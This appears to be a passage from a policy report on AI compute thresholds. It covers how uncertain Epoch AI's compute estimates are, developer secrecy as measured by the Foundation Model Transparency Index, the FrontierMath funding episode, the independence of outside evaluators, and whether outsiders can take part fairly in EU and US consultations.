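Epoch AI grades each record in its database by its uncertainty. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are now 90% intervals, so about one value in ten should fall outside its range even if the grades are right.

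For four models discussed in earlier sections, the grades imply the ranges below.

| Model | Estimate | Grade | 90% range | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Speculative | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
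| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 9.7 × 10^23 to 9.7 × 10^25 | Uncertain | Probably not |

GPT-4 is an awkward case for the EU, whose threshold was meant to capture it. Epoch AI based its estimate on second-hand reports that gave a rough idea of the chips and the length of the run. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate is

log10(2.1) / (log10(31) / 1.645) ≈ 0.36

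standard deviations above the threshold (1.645 is the number of standard deviations on each side of a 90% interval). That makes the chance that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 operations about 64%. By the same calculation, there is a 78% chance that Grok 4 exceeded California's 10^26.

To be 95% sure that a model is over a threshold, an outsider needs an estimate of at least the threshold multiplied by the full uncertainty factor for the estimate's grade. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, that means 3 × 10^25 for a Confident estimate, 10^26 for a Likely one and 3.1 × 10^26 for a Speculative one. These ranges may be somewhat too wide, because the grade describes the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, and the compute figure could be more certain than that. Still, with ranges this wide, an outsider could rarely prove that a particular company had failed to notify the Commission.

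Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores by assuming that compute tracks capability. Using these estimates to test that assumption would be circular, so Epoch tells users to leave them out of any analysis of the relationship. The more developers keep secret, the fewer recent models researchers can use to test the assumption, which is the main justification for compute thresholds.

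For several of the strongest models of 2026, Epoch AI's August table doesn't have even an estimate of this quality.

### What developers disclose

The best measure of disclosure is a yearly index by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information, nine of them about compute. Developers earned an average of 26% of the compute points. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, each got all nine and together account for most of the compute points awarded. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney got none.

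IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose the compute of their final training run, and neither seems to be the kind of developer the thresholds are aimed at. IBM said it spent about $2 million on the final pre-training run for its model, and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, those sums would pay for roughly 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least.

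Outsiders know more about some of the other companies than the compute scores suggest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got no point for total compute, but each disclosed the size of its training data and basic facts about its model, including the model's size. Anyone can use those figures to estimate compute with the 6 × N × D rule, provided that N is the number of active parameters. Readers can't do this from the documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, which got no point for either training data size or basic model facts.

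The average score on the whole Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged, added 55 new ones and deliberately made several others harder to satisfy. The drop in participation is better evidence of growing secrecy. The number of companies willing to prepare a report for the index halved, from 14 to seven, even though the researchers approached more of them. The share of approached companies that agreed fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some information has also disappeared. AI21 Labs disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024, but gave no figure for its flagship model in 2025.

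Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate yearly survey of the field, found the same pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The survey adds that compute can be estimated independently and has continued to rise. That is true of the field as a whole, but a good estimate for a single model depends on the details these companies withhold.

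Regulators in the EU can get the missing figures. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, in which a company records its model's size, training time and training compute, and how it measured the compute. The AI Office can request the whole form. Companies that build on the model are entitled to some of the entries, but not those on compute. The public has no right to any of it, though the Code encourages companies to consider publishing parts.

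Firms that modify someone else's model need to know the original model's training compute to apply the Commission's one-third rule, but the form has providers report that number to the AI Office and not to them. AFME suggested in 2025 that chip and cloud companies might need to change their service terms so that customers receive compute data, as some already do for carbon emissions.

### Five kinds of access

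A critic of a threshold may need the reasoning behind the number, the data and code behind a forecast, the developers' own records, confidential access for trusted experts, or a procedure that requires the deciding body to consider criticism. Each is relevant to different assumptions.

| What outsiders could get | Assumptions it helps to test | What it could cost | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|---|
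| Reasoning behind a number | Compute tracks risk | Little, unless the reasons include classified threats | Everyone, for the EU's 10^23; officials only, for the expert forecast behind the US 10^26 |
| Forecast data and code | The frontier grows at a known rate; efficiency improves slowly | Little for public data, but company forecasts reveal business plans | Everyone, for Epoch AI's data; the AI Office, for forecasts under the Code |
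| Developers' compute and test records | Developers count alike; post-training and inference matter little | Rivals learn about costs and methods; test questions leak | The developers; the AI Office, on request |
| Confidential access for vetted experts | Any of the five | Leaks, and conclusions that the public must take on trust | Evaluators with a developer's permission; experts appointed by a regulator |
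| Notice, time, money and a reasoned answer | None directly | Delay and staff time | Commenters on ordinary US rules; EU providers, for their own models |

Publishing the reasoning is the easiest reform, because whoever chose the number should have worked it out first. Classified evidence is a weaker excuse for withholding it than it seems. The US Commerce Department could have kept its evidence of specific threats secret and still explained why those threats justified a threshold of 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^25, or what kind of test result would have changed its decision.

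Critics can use open data and code to test a forecast's growth rate, but not to fill in compute figures that developers keep secret. If Epoch AI has to leave more models out of its counts for that reason, the frontier will appear to be growing more slowly than it is.

Developers' records would fill that gap, and the usual objection is that they would help competitors. How much they would help depends on what the developer reveals. If a company publishes both its training compute C and the number of training tokens D, a rival can work out the number of active parameters:

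N = C / (6 × D)

The total alone reveals much less. A company could reveal even less by publishing only whether a model is below 10^25 operations, above 10^26, or in between. Rivals would learn little about how the company trained the model, but outsiders could count the models above each threshold and test the forecasts described earlier. Someone would still have to see the company's records to check how it counted the operations.

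Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but companies may use it too broadly. Anthropic and Google cite security to explain why they don't disclose some items on the transparency index. Yet both describe how they protect their model weights from theft, in enough detail to satisfy Wan and colleagues, who think these disclosures do little or no harm to that protection.

To check the assumption that post-training and inference make little difference, an outsider would want test records showing how the same model performed before and after post-training, and with different amounts of time to work on each question. Published results rarely allow these comparisons. Twelve of the 13 developers in the index disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No developer adequately disclosed how far the test questions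 overlapped with its training data. Benchmark audits have shown that releasing prompts can put the questions into the next model's training data. Releasing the code and settings with only a sample of the questions would reduce that problem.

Regulators could also check compute figures with cloud companies, as Heim and Koessler propose. Nine of the 13 companies in the index name their compute provider, so a regulator would know whom to ask. A cloud company's records would show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They might not separate the final training run from failed experiments, which the EU's count leaves out. They also wouldn't help with a developer that owns its chips, as Google does. The cloud company may also have a stake in the answer. Amazon, for example, supplies Anthropic and invests in it.

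Vetted experts could inspect information that should be kept from the public and rivals. In the EU, the scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Confidentiality would limit what those experts could publish, but even a short finding can be useful. For example, they could report that two experts had recalculated a model's training compute and found it at least 20% below the threshold, which would tell rivals almost nothing about the model. Readers would still have to trust the experts, so it matters who pays them and who can stop them from publishing.

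### Who pays for the checking

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how a funding arrangement can damage trust in good work. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development. Epoch AI acknowledged this publicly only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

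There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and its payment evidently didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing an unfavorable result. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than the one OpenAI had reported. The gap may have had innocent causes, such as a different version of the model or less computing time for each question. The harm came from the delay in disclosure, since readers of the first results couldn't take the funding into account.

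Epoch AI's independence matters well beyond one benchmark because so many people rely on its compute data. Funding is less of a worry for that data, since readers can recalculate an estimate from Epoch's notes but can't recalculate a score on secret problems. Heim and Koessler recommend guidance on measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an interest in how regulators count compute, but critics can likewise read the guidance and dispute any step.

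Companies also hire evaluators to test their models for dangerous abilities. Of the 13 developers in the index, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclose whom they hire. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba are among those that don't. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers has reason to avoid upsetting them, though payment doesn't prove bias. Unpaid evaluators face similar pressure because the developer decides whether to give them access next time.

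The EU has yet to settle what independence should mean for outside evaluators. On 12 June, the AI Office invited experts, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), to an online workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have under the Code of Practice. It planned the workshop for 15 July, less than three weeks before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Applicants needed a record of high-quality evaluations or influential writing on the subject. The evaluation experience listed in the call included "white-box" work, which examines a model's internal workings and requires the developer's permission if the model is closed. Some of the people best qualified to advise on independence will therefore have relied on developers for access, and the AI Office should at least publish those ties. The workshop did not cover the scientific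 panel or the experts whom the Commission appoints itself, who come under separate rules.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could watch a training run as it happens and see models used only internally, which is better than testing a finished product. But access doesn't give them the freedom to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment showed. The White House accord has a different weakness, because the companies hire their own external auditors and can presumably choose others next time.

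A good agreement would let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the company's approval, allow redactions only on named security or commercial grounds, and require a public list of what the company removed. METR obtained the last of these from Anthropic. Paying the evaluator from a common fund or through a regulator would also help, so that an unwelcome finding didn't put its income at risk.

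The transparency index discloses two small ties of its own to AI companies. Kevin Klyman, a member of the team, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and a colleague independently reviewed his work. The team also used a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to search for information about six companies, including Anthropic, and reviewed everything the tool retrieved. These disclosures let readers judge how much the ties matter, an opportunity FrontierMath's first readers did not have.

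### Time and money in consultations

Responding to a technical consultation takes expertise, and companies that sell AI can pay for more of it than most of their critics can. The best-known measurements of whether this lets companies dominate consultations come from outside AI. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the rules agencies finally adopted. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted.

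That is a reason for concern, though it can't be applied directly to AI thresholds. The rules are decades old, and most American rules attract far less public attention than AI does. "Business" is also too broad a category for these disputes. The banks that answered the EU's consultation wanted AI developers to disclose more about their compute, while developers have reasons to disclose less, so counting them together would obscure the main conflict of interest.

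One person could sort the 67 comments on the American export Framework by type of sender and by what each asked for. This would show who took part but not who had influence, since the Bureau never answered the comments. Outsiders can't do the same for the EU's consultation on general-purpose models while the responses remain unpublished.

For the transparency index, researchers sent each of the 13 companies a draft of its scores and invited corrections. Companies clarified or updated an average of about 19 items, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. Here the effort produced better information, which is the purpose of a consultation. But if replying to a regulator has a similar effect, organisations without the staff to reply will be at a disadvantage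 even when the regulator treats everyone fairly.

Short deadlines make it harder for outsiders to take part. Experts had nine days, from 12 to 21 June, to apply for the AI Office's workshop on independence. A company with a policy team in Brussels can easily meet that deadline, but a university researcher might not see the announcement in time. People who already belonged to the AI Office's network of evaluators had less to do, since they only had to mention their membership. Longer deadlines would add little to the AI Office's expenses. Paying independent researchers to analyse a proposed number would cost more, but small grants could cover work such as recalculating a compute estimate or rerunning a forecast with a different growth rate.
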